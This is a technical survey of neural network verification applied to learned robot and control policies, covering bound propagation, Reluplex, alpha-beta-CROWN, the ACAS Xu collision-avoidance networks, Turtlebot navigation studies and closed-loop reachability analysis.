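# Neural network verification inside the testing of learned robot and control policies: hybrid methods and their limits of scale

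## What a verifier proves about a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by trial and reward. A program tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts the rule so that high scores become more frequent. The rule is called a policy, or a controller in control engineering. It is a function that maps what a robot observes to its next action. In current work the policy is almost always a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

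A policy reads the robot's state x and outputs an action u = π(x). Motors and physics then carry the robot to a new state f(x, u), where f is the dynamics model, and the policy reads that state next. Together, the policy and the system form the closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). This matters for testing because a policy, unlike an image classifier, helps to produce its own future inputs, so a small error now can lead to a state that training never covered. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still break a safety rule over a long run, because the errors compound.

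### What test runs leave open

The usual way to gain confidence in a policy is to run it many times in simulation and count the failures. This works well for common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If a policy crashes from one starting state in a million, a hundred thousand random test runs will find no crash about 90 percent of the time, and even 1.5 million runs will miss the failure about 22 percent of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tester draws starting states in the same proportions as the real world. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes more generally that the input space is effectively infinite and that good performance on a large sample may not carry over to the next input.

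Falsification is a form of testing in which an optimiser searches for a run that fails, instead of drawing runs at random. It can, for example, follow the gradient of some measure of how close the robot came to a collision. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, group falsification with validation methods that are related to formal verification but give weaker guarantees. A single failing run shows that the policy can fail, but if the search finds none, it is hard to tell whether the policy is safe or the optimiser got stuck.

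### The query and its three answers

A neural network verifier checks a whole region of inputs at once. The user supplies a verification query, which consists of a network f, a region X of inputs and a property, written as a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to settle is that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

Marzari and colleagues give a typical case from robot navigation. The policy takes laser distance readings and some features of the goal, and gives a score to each of three moves, forward, left and right. The robot makes the move with the highest score. X contains every reading within a given sensor error of one that shows an obstacle straight ahead. The property is that "forward" never gets the highest score on X.

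The verifier can return a proof that the property holds throughout X, a counterexample, or "unknown". A counterexample is a concrete input in X for which the property fails, and anyone can check it by running the network on it once. The verifier returns "unknown" when its approximations are too coarse or it runs out of time.

A policy with one input and two ReLUs is enough to see all of this at work:

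u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Here x can represent a position error and u a motor command. The command rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0 and then stays at 1. The property to verify is that the motor never runs hard in reverse, meaning u ≥ −0.5. The true range of u is [0, 1], so the property holds by a margin of 0.5, and a decent verifier should prove it. If the property were u ≥ 0.5 instead, the correct result would be a counterexample, such as x = −1, where u = 0.

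A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Safety depends on soundness because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous controller, whereas an incomplete one only fails to give an answer in some cases.

Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by using over-approximation. Computing the exact set of outputs that a network can produce over X takes a lot of computation, so the verifier computes a larger set of simpler shape, such as a box, that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. If this larger set contains no unsafe outputs, safety is proved. If it only partly overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap. Liu and colleagues allow an incomplete solver to return "violated" in this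 case and warn that the property may still hold, but "unknown" is more accurate. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the case in which the over-approximated set lies wholly inside the unsafe set. This proves that every input in the region fails, but the absence of such a violation is no evidence of safety.

### Exact solving: one case per ReLU

A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through unchanged) or inactive (it outputs zero). On the part of the region where a given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs occurs, the network is a single linear function. Searching for a violation within that part is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

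The toy policy has two ReLUs, so there are four activation patterns. With both active, x is at least 0 and u = (x + 1) − x = 1. With only the first active, x lies between −1 and 0 and u = x + 1, which falls below −0.5 only when x < −1.5, which is outside the region. With both inactive, x can only be −1, where u = 0. Having only the second active is impossible, because it would require both x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 0. No pattern contains a violation, so the property holds.

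Two families of general-purpose solver can do this bookkeeping. SMT solvers (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic, and a ReLU enters as an if-then-else: if z ≥ 0 then y = z, otherwise y = 0. Mixed-integer solvers take linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote out both encodings. In the mixed-integer one, slightly condensed, a ReLU with input z and output y gets a switch b, which is 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value that can occur:

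y ≥ 0, −M(1 − b) ≤ z − y ≤ M(1 − b), y ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b.

With b = 1, the middle pair forces y = z, and the last two inequalities have no effect. With b = 0, the last two force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the middle pair has no effect. The solver receives these constraints for every ReLU, along with the linear equations that connect the layers, the region X and the *negation* of the property. Any assignment that satisfies all of these constraints is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

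Verification is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns, which is a 91-digit number for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case, so a better encoding is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general.

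The proof converts 3-SAT problems into networks. A 3-SAT problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The verifier then looks for an input that makes the clause outputs add up to the number of clauses. The inputs must also be kept from taking values between 0 and 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 for each input x would do this, since on the interval [0, 1] the expression is 0 only at the two ends. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

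This describes the worst case. Networks trained to fly aircraft do not encode adversarial logic puzzles, so it was reasonable to hope that a verifier could skip most of the 2^n patterns.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The first large case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At the time, its developers had mostly worked with a lookup table that mapped sensor measurements to advice. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks could replace it and took up less than 3 megabytes. The networks were trained to imitate the table, so they are not strictly products of reinforcement learning, but the approach behind the table involves solving a Markov decision process, the mathematical setting of reinforcement learning.

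Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine, select one of the 45 networks. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

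Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that the networks, which are continuous functions, never behave faultily. But verification tools at the time could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. When Katz and colleagues gave existing solvers eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, with four hours for each, two of the four SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three. Its logs showed that it finished quickly when it could avoid splitting a ReLU into cases and otherwise ran out of time.

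The Reluplex algorithm delays splitting ReLUs into active and inactive cases. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, which starts with a trial assignment that violates some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs out-of-range variables first, then mismatched pairs, and splits a ReLU only after its pair has needed repair five times. Throughout the search, it tightens the bounds on each variable and drops any ReLU whose input can no longer change sign. Because of this tightening, splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the states of the rest. Reluplex answered all eight simple queries, including five that none of the general solvers had answered. The slowest took 93 seconds.

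The main experiment used ten properties that an aviation engineer might care about. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet directly ahead and closing. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing. Another requires that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on four more. A third property, which covers a very large region, forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. Reluplex timed out on the one network tested for it.

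A counterexample shows that the network and the property disagree, but somebody still has to work out which of the two is wrong. For one property, Reluplex returned an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy. Another property failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder, but the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the engineers decided that this was acceptable.

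Verification time depended as much on the size of the input region as on the network. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input leave the advice unchanged. For one test point, the check took 6 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01 and four hours with a tolerance of 0.1.

### Bounding instead of solving

The verifiers that now dominate start with guaranteed bounds that are fast to compute, and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

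The simplest bounds are intervals. The verifier passes the input range through the network layer by layer and records a lower and upper bound on each unit's value. For the toy policy, x in [−1, 1] gives x + 1 in [0, 2], so the first ReLU outputs something in [0, 2] and the second something in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second from the first puts u in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This bound is sound but useless here, because −1 is below −0.5 and the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. For u to equal −1, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which happens at x = −1, while the second output 1, which happens at x = 1.

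One remedy is to cut the region in two and bound each half. On [−1, 0], the second ReLU is always inactive and the first outputs something in [0, 1], so u lies in [0, 1]. On [0, 1], the first ReLU outputs something in [1, 2] and the second something in [0, 1], so u lies in [0, 2]. Both lower bounds are 0, so one cut is enough to prove the property. This method, called branch and bound, bounds the region, splits it if the bound is too loose, bounds the pieces, and repeats until every piece has a proof or some piece yields a counterexample.

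The other remedy is a better bound. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU can range from l to h, with l negative and h positive. On this range the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. If the range does not straddle zero, the ReLU is already linear there and needs no approximation. For the second ReLU of the toy policy, l = −1 and h = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The first has inputs in [0, 2] and is simply x + 1. Therefore

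u ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0,

and the proof is complete without any split. The bound succeeds where the intervals failed because both terms are still expressions in the same x when the subtraction happens, and most of the conflict between them cancels.

For a deep network, the verifier applies the same substitution backwards from the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in a tutorial for control engineers. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each one that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step until only the input is left. The final bound is F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the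 region. Over a box, the verifier can minimize this linear function directly by setting each coordinate to one end of its range according to the sign of its coefficient. The lines require bounds l and h for each ReLU, which the verifier can get by running the same procedure with that unit as the output. A whole backward pass takes about as much computation as one gradient, the basic operation of neural network training, and runs on the same graphics processors.

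α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, takes its name from two sets of adjustable numbers. The α are the slopes of the lower lines. Any choice between 0 and 1 is sound, and some are better than others. In the toy policy the upper bound on u works out as 2 − α, so α = 0 gives 2 and α = 1 gives the exact value, 1. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network, and can stop at any moment with a valid bound in hand.

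Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs. The alternative is to split on a single ReLU inside the network, with one branch where its input is positive and one where it is negative. This makes the ReLU linear in both branches, but the part of the input region that belongs to each branch is no longer a box, and plain bound propagation cannot use the extra condition. Older verifiers passed each branch to a linear programming solver, which enforces the condition but is slow and runs badly on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead adds each split condition to the bound as a penalty, weighted by a multiplier β ≥ 0.

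In the toy policy, the branch where the second ReLU is inactive has x ≤ 0 and u = x + 1. Propagation that still ranges over all of [−1, 1] gives u ≤ 2. Adding −βx to x + 1 keeps the upper bound valid for any β ≥ 0, because the added term cannot be negative where x ≤ 0. The bound becomes u ≤ 1 + (1 − β)x, and β = 1 gives u ≤ 1, the true maximum. Since every β ≥ 0 is sound, gradient steps can tune β too. On image-classification benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programming.

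Splitting on ReLUs also restores completeness. There are finitely many ReLUs, and once a branch has fixed all the undecided ones, the network is linear there and needs no approximation. The worst case is still 2^n branches, which is consistent with the problem's NP-completeness. Splitting the input reduces the approximation error more gradually, by narrowing the range [l, h] of each ReLU's input z. At z = 0, the upper line exceeds the ReLU by −lh/(h − l), which is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 0.25 for [−0.5, 0.5]. The error disappears once the range lies on one side of zero.

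For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend running these parts in order of how much computation they take, starting with the least. The first is an attack, which uses gradient descent from many starting points to search for a violation. This is falsification in the sense above, and it ends the query at once if it succeeds. Otherwise, the verifier runs one pass of bound propagation. If that is inconclusive, branch and bound cuts the input box into pieces and bounds tens of thousands of them at a time. It usually cuts along the coordinate with the largest product of box width and coefficient size in a. The verifier also runs further attacks on the pieces as they shrink. If the query is still unresolved at the time limit, the answer is "unknown".

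The aircraft networks give a rough measure of progress. They are now a standard benchmark of 186 queries in the yearly verification contest. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools, including α,β-CROWN, decided every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47.

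### From one query to a working robot

All of these answers concern one evaluation of a function over one region. Proving that an aircraft network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder dead ahead does not show that an aircraft following its advice stays safe. That depends on the closed loop, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from operations it supports, so a user can include the dynamics model in the query along with the policy. The query then covers one full step of the loop, but a run has hundreds of steps, the model may be wrong, and some simulators are not functions of this kind.

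Researchers have therefore built verifiers into larger procedures, which divide the work between proof, sampling and training in five ways. The most limited approach proves properties of single decisions and leaves whole runs to simulation. A second goes further by chaining the steps together and bounding every state that the closed loop can reach. Certificate methods train a second function of the state, whose properties imply stability or safety, and use the verifier to look for states where those properties fail, so they do not need to follow the run. A fourth approach changes the controller itself, using the verifier's bounds in training so that the eventual proof is easy. The fifth proves what can be proved and covers the rest with samples and a statistical guarantee.

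These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the number of state variables or the size of the network limits the size of a proof. The second is whether anyone can verify a simulator with contacts or camera images. The third is whether an engineer learns more about the physical robot from a proof about a model than from a large number of sampled runs.

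## Checking single decisions inside a test loop

In the most limited division of work, the verifier checks only the policy, one decision at a time, and a simulator computes what happens next. Because the simulator only has to run, it can include contacts, delays and moving obstacles that a verifier might not accept as input. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and rate it the most mature class of tools for learned policies, since ordinary network verifiers can be used without a model of the environment.

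### From a test run to a query and back

The navigation robot from the earlier example has a policy that scores the moves forward, left and right. The tester runs the policy in the simulator, records every observation, and selects those with an obstacle close ahead for verification queries, because the rule against driving forward applies only to them. The tester then draws a box around each selected observation to include every reading within the expected sensor error.

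The forbidden event is that "forward" wins, meaning that its score is at least as high as those of both "left" and "right". The verifier searches the box for a reading where this happens. Bound propagation can settle the query in one pass if "left" beats "forward" everywhere in the box, or if "right" does. If "left" wins in one part of the box and "right" in another, the verifier has to split the box first. The tester can write the query in VNN-LIB, a shared file format, and pass it to α,β-CROWN, Marabou (the successor of Reluplex) or another standard tool.

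If the verifier returns a counterexample, the tester resets the simulator to the recorded state, gives the policy the altered reading for one step, and lets the run continue. The robot may hit the obstacle, or it may roll forward a few centimetres, get a better reading and turn away, in which case the policy broke the rule without doing any harm. The tester then either rejects the policy or trains it further on the situations where it failed.

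*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for the retraining step. It collects "retrain areas", the parts of the state space where the policy broke a desired behaviour. New training episodes start either from the usual uniform distribution or inside these areas, and a decaying factor controls the switch. Across hundreds of random seeds on locomotion, power network and navigation tasks, the method improved performance and reduced the experience needed for training.

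*VESPA* (2026) also trains on counterexamples, although its policies are decision trees and its queries span many steps. On one task, fine-tuning from counterexample regions took two rounds to reach the number of verified safe steps that an uninformed baseline reached in ten. On another task, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a fully proven policy. A tester could not have identified the safe policies by their average reward instead of verifying them.

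### Choosing among 780 policies

Training the same network from different random seeds produces policies that can look equally good in simulation. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used Marabou to choose among such policies. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot 3, had to reach a target without a map. The policy received seven laser distances, spaced 30 degrees apart across the front half-circle, along with the angle and distance to the target. It had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and three outputs, for forward, left and right. The team trained 260 policies with each of three common algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96 percent of training runs.

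Each query covered a region of possible observations rather than starting from a visited state. For a forward collision, the region contained every observation in which the front laser shows an obstacle too close for another step, the other lasers show room to turn, and the target is still some distance away. The policy failed if it chose "forward" anywhere in this region. Two similar properties covered obstacles slightly to the left and to the right. The robot turns on the spot, so only a forward step can cause a collision, and a single decision is enough to show the fault.

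Three further properties concerned robots that turn on the spot forever. Checking them requires looking at several decisions in a row, which normally requires a model of what the robot will see next. Amir and colleagues avoided the need for such a model by using a robot whose turning angle equals the angle between neighbouring lasers. After a right turn, the readings l1 to l7 become l2 to l8, and only l8 is new. They could therefore search for an endless left-right alternation by chaining two copies of the network in a query, and for a full circle by chaining twelve.

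Marabou received 4,680 queries, each with a 12-hour limit. Single-decision queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes, and twelve-step queries a few hours. About 10 percent of all queries timed out, all of them twelve-step queries.

| Training algorithm | Policies | Policies with at least one single-step collision |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 |

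Only two of the 780 policies passed all six checks, both trained with PPO. The team then ran a binary search over the distance to an obstacle straight ahead, to find how close it could be before a policy would no longer drive forward. One of the two policies needed twice as much room as the other. A user can therefore pick a policy that is safe on these properties without being needlessly conservative.

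On the collision properties, Marabou found 2,126 violations. A gradient attack, which takes less computation, found 1,421, so using it alone would have undercounted the violations. Amir and colleagues reproduced collisions and endless loops on the physical robot, so at least some of the counterexamples were real.

Still, the count of 752 colliding policies is a poor guide to how often such a robot would crash. Each of these policies had at least one bad reading somewhere in a large region, but each had also succeeded in at least 96 percent of its training runs. The count doesn't distinguish a policy with one bad reading from a policy that is wrong across half the region. This may not matter much for ruling out candidates, since training another policy is easy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, a 2023 paper, applies the same kind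 of selection to steering an endoscope through a simulated colon.

### Violations as a training penalty

A graded measure is more useful for training than a yes or no. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the "violation", the share of a region of inputs in which the policy picks the forbidden action. They define a task-level property as a rule that someone who knows the task can write as a range of inputs and an action to avoid. Their robot's inputs were 11 laser readings and two numbers for the position of the goal. One property forbade "forward" whenever the scaled front reading was between 0 and 0.05, whatever the other lasers showed and wherever the goal was.

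Marchesini and colleagues subtracted the violation from the reward whenever the robot entered a region covered by a property. This penalizes the policy for what it would do in similar situations, before any collision. The usual collision penalty applies only after the robot has collided and gives no information about nearby states.

Exact verification was too slow to use during training, because computing the violation took an average of 2 minutes 37 seconds and had to be repeated many times. Marchesini and colleagues therefore estimated the violation by running the network on random points from the region. With 100 points, this took about 0.05 seconds and gave a mean violation of 76.0 percent, compared with an exact value of 76.5 percent. They used the formal verifier only after training, to measure the finished policies.

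In a task with moving obstacles, the exact violations of the three main properties added up to 0.31 for policies trained with the new penalty on violations, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary collision penalty and 1.0 for no penalty. The team then tested the best policies in an unfamiliar arena where the robot could drive through obstacles but incurred a collision cost for doing so. Policies trained with the new penalty reached 7.7 goals on average with a collision cost of 17.9, while those trained with the ordinary penalty reached 6.4 goals with a cost of 25.5. Policies trained without a penalty reached 10.0 goals, but their cost was 52.0.

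The penalty made violations rarer but didn't eliminate them, so it guarantees nothing by itself. Its effect also depends on how well people write the properties. On average, fewer than one hand-written property covered each unsafe state the robot reached. Marchesini and colleagues therefore generated a new property at each unsafe state, from a small box around that state and the action the robot had just taken.

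### Verifying along recorded runs

The results on Turtlebot selection and violation penalties are early, and neither study ran a formal query at each step of a run. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They recorded runs of a simulated Turtlebot among eight cylindrical obstacles and called the verifier POLAR at every recorded state. POLAR returned guaranteed bounds on the policy's two outputs, forward speed and turning speed, allowing for an error of up to 0.01 in each observation.

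He and colleagues used these bounds to take the lowest, middle and highest value of each output. They simulated the nine combinations for one control interval with a simple model of the robot's motion, and rated the state as safe if none led to a collision. The bounds on the action are proven, but the collision check tests only nine of infinitely many possible actions, and He and colleagues say that it does not prove closed-loop safety.

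POLAR took an average of 2.5 seconds to check each state, using ten processor threads. At that rate, checking a 1,000-step run would take about 42 minutes. Checking 100,000 such runs, a modest number for a simulation campaign, would take almost eight years on the same machine. The network's hidden layers also had only 26 units each, because POLAR's approximation errors build up in larger networks.

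This figure depends heavily on the tool. The queries along a recorded run are independent, so a verifier that bounds tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor could take all 1,000 in one batch. Most of the time would then go to the boxes that the first pass leaves undecided. If 100 of them each took the full 116 seconds that the verification contest allows for an aircraft query, they would add more than three hours. Measuring the exact violation of one property at every step would take about 44 hours at the speed that Marchesini and colleagues reported, while their sampled estimate would take less than a minute. It seems sensible to check only the states where a rule applies.

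The results also show that safe decisions and safe runs are only loosely related. In runs that ended in a collision, the verifier-based check still rated between 85 and 94 percent of states as safe, depending on the training method. One bad decision is enough to cause a collision, and most of the run takes place before it. The average over states is therefore a poor guide to how often a policy collides. Policies from TD3, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, collided in 15 percent of runs and had 98.4 percent of their states rated safe. Policies from RCPO, which penalises expected cost, collided in 4 percent of runs but had fewer of their states rated safe, at 97.4 percent.

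He and colleagues then tested their own policy on a physical robot in 500 trials. Collisions rose from 1.7 percent in simulation to 8.0 percent, while the share of safe states stayed at about 99 percent. They take the steady share as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real world. It seems at least as plausible that the measure failed to reflect a nearly fivefold increase in collisions.

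### Readings that no situation produces

A counterexample is spurious if the network breaks the rule on an input that the robot could never receive. A box lets each input vary independently, but real sensor readings depend on each other. For example, a flat wall one metre ahead gives 1 metre on the front laser and about 1.15 metres on the lasers 30 degrees to either side. A wide box also contains readings in which one beam detects the wall close by and the next beam doesn't detect it at all.

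How much this matters depends on the region. In a small noise box most points are plausible, since each laser has its own error. But the observations in the study by He and colleagues also include the robot's previous action, which is not a sensor reading. Their box varies it too, although the robot knows exactly what it did. For the large regions in the Turtlebot study, Amir and colleagues assume that the robot can meet any combination of sensor readings. This is fairly reasonable with only seven beams and no map, because somebody could arrange small obstacles to produce almost any pattern. It would not be reasonable with hundreds of beams or a camera.

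When a property ranges over all inputs, counterexamples often lie outside the data that the network will ever process and are then of little value. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as a basic problem and proposes restricting the query to inputs from the data distribution. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A second network generates runway images from the aircraft's position and a few hidden variables, and the verifier searches over the position and these variables instead of over pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so the controller may still violate the property on other real images.

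The problem is worse for policies with memory, because their decisions depend on an internal state built up over earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods cannot determine which internal states a real history could produce. Replaying the run from its beginning can reject a spurious counterexample, but it cannot make a failed proof succeed.

### States that no run visits

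Small boxes around visited states avoid most spurious counterexamples, but they cover very little of the input space. Suppose a policy has nine inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A box that allows an error of 0.01 in each direction fills 0.02⁹ of the space, or about 5 parts in 10¹⁶, so a run of 1,000 steps covers at most 5 parts in 10¹³. These fractions understate coverage of the inputs that matter, because much of the remaining space consists of readings that never occur, but a rare failure can easily lie outside every box.

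Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, make this complaint about earlier checks around fixed points, which also require an expert to decide which points matter. Their alternative covers a policy's whole operating range at once. The query contains two copies of the network. One receives an arbitrary state x, and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change. The property limits how far the two actions may differ, or in which direction. For example, a network that controls internet traffic should not send faster when more packets get lost. A comparable rule for a robot would be that a nearer obstacle must never make it drive faster. Zangooei and colleagues keep such queries tractable by breaking them into smaller ones that compare particular outputs of the two copies. They tested the method on video streaming,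 wireless networks and congestion control.

Whole-range queries include the implausible inputs that small boxes exclude. A tester therefore has to choose between missing real failures and sorting through unrealistic ones, and I see no box size that avoids both. A successful whole-range proof avoids both problems, though, because it covers the real inputs along with the impossible ones. It also replaces thousands of queries along individual runs.

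The user can still act on the result when the proof fails. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a verifier to divide the input space into regions that are proved safe and regions that may be unsafe. The policy runs freely in the safe regions, and elsewhere the robot switches on a shield, a separate program that checks each action and overrides the unsafe ones. An implausible counterexample therefore adds only a little computing time, and only if the robot comes near it. The guarantee still covers only the actions that the shield is set up to treat as unsafe.

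### Safe decisions that add up to an unsafe run

A proof about single decisions may cover every possible input and still miss failures that develop over a sequence of decisions. In the Turtlebot study, a single left or right turn is harmless, but verification with Marabou showed that 214 of the 260 PPO policies could alternate between the two forever. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes the single-decision properties of the ACAS Xu networks as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

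Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how large the gap can be. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions through the equations of motion and usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. The encounter remained unsafe when they replayed it on the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when a turn command from the network brought it back in.

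Simulation would probably not have closed this gap. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. A batch averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were also closing vertically. In 150 million runs of the latter kind, collisions occurred only when the aircraft following the networks' advice flew at 343 feet per second or slower. The backward search found a collision with that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

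The best answer to this objection is to choose the single-decision rule more carefully. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car at a distance p > 0 from a wall. The controller sets the velocity v directly and acts at least once every T seconds. A plausible rule might forbid reversing faster than 1 metre per second near the wall. A car that starts 0.9 metres away and backs towards the wall at a steady 0.3 metres per second obeys this rule at every decision but hits the wall after three seconds.

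Prebet and colleagues require p + Tv > 0 instead. If the car is moving towards the wall, p + Tv is the closest it can get before the next decision, so that decision also starts from a positive distance. The same argument applies to every later decision, so the car never reaches the wall. The verifier only has to prove that the network's choice of v satisfies this inequality for every p > 0, which is an ordinary query about one decision.

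Prebet and colleagues did the same for highway driving, using a proved model of two cars in one lane with limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time. The resulting conditions contain polynomials, which standard verifiers do not accept, so they used a specialised tool, NCubeV, which found many counterexamples in two trained networks. They attribute these partly to the training simulator, which did not match the written specification of the task. A tester who replayed the failures in that simulator might have missed the mismatch. But the rule that ensures individually checked decisions produce a safe run came from the proved model of how the cars move, and checking one decision at a time was attractive mainly because it would not require such a model.

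## Proving the whole run by bounding every reachable state

Prebet and colleagues needed a proved model of the car's motion before they could write a safe rule for single decisions. A tester can also use such a model more directly, through reachability analysis, which computes every state that the closed loop can reach. Its supporters hold that only a statement about the closed loop counts as a safety proof.

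The user supplies a set of starting states, a dynamics model, a set of unsafe states and the length of the run, called the horizon. For each time step, the tool computes a set that contains every state the system can reach at that step. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, this proves that none of the infinitely many runs from the starting set fails within the horizon.

### Alternating between policy and dynamics

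The tool first bounds the actions that the policy can take anywhere in the current set of states. It then passes these states and actions through the dynamics model to get the next set of states, and repeats both steps. Many dynamics models run in continuous time, with the action held fixed for a control period such as 0.1 seconds. For these models, the tool must also bound the states between decisions.

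The toy policy u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) controls a system whose next state is x⁺ = x − 0.5u. For x in the starting interval [−1, 1], the next state is 0.5x − 0.5 if x is negative and x − 0.5 otherwise. The true set of next states is therefore [−1, 0.5].

A tool that stores only ranges tracks x in [−1, 1] and u in [0, 1]. If it treats the two as independent, x − 0.5u can be as low as −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and as high as 1 − 0 = 1. Neither value can occur, because the policy outputs 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1. The error grows with each step, as the lower end drops by another 0.5. After ten steps the computed range is [−6, 1], while the true set has shrunk to about [−1, −0.996]. If there were a wall at −1.25, the proof would fail at the first step, although the robot never reaches the wall.

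Keeping u as an expression in x fixes this. On [−1, 1], the policy satisfies (x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ x + 1. Substituting the lower line gives x⁺ ≤ 0.75x − 0.25, which is at most 0.5. The upper line gives x⁺ ≥ 0.5x − 0.5, which is at least −1. These bounds give exactly the true set, [−1, 0.5].

The upper line x + 1 bounds the action poorly, since it allows u = 2. The line u ≤ 1 gives the exact maximum, but it yields only x⁺ ≥ x − 0.5, so the lower end falls back to −1.5. A verifier that tunes its lines to the action alone can therefore loosen the bounds on the reachable set. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving α,β-CROWN the policy and the dynamics as a single function, then bounding it one step at a time.

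Iterating still loses information if the tool reduces the set to a box after every step. Putting several steps into one query, as Amir and colleagues did with twelve copies of their network, preserves how later states depend on earlier ones, but it makes the function deeper and harder to bound.

### Ways to store a set of states

With more than one state variable, the shape of the stored set matters even if the policy does nothing. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees at each step. A tool that stores boxes must enclose the tilted square in a new upright box with sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the stored box is 16 times as wide.

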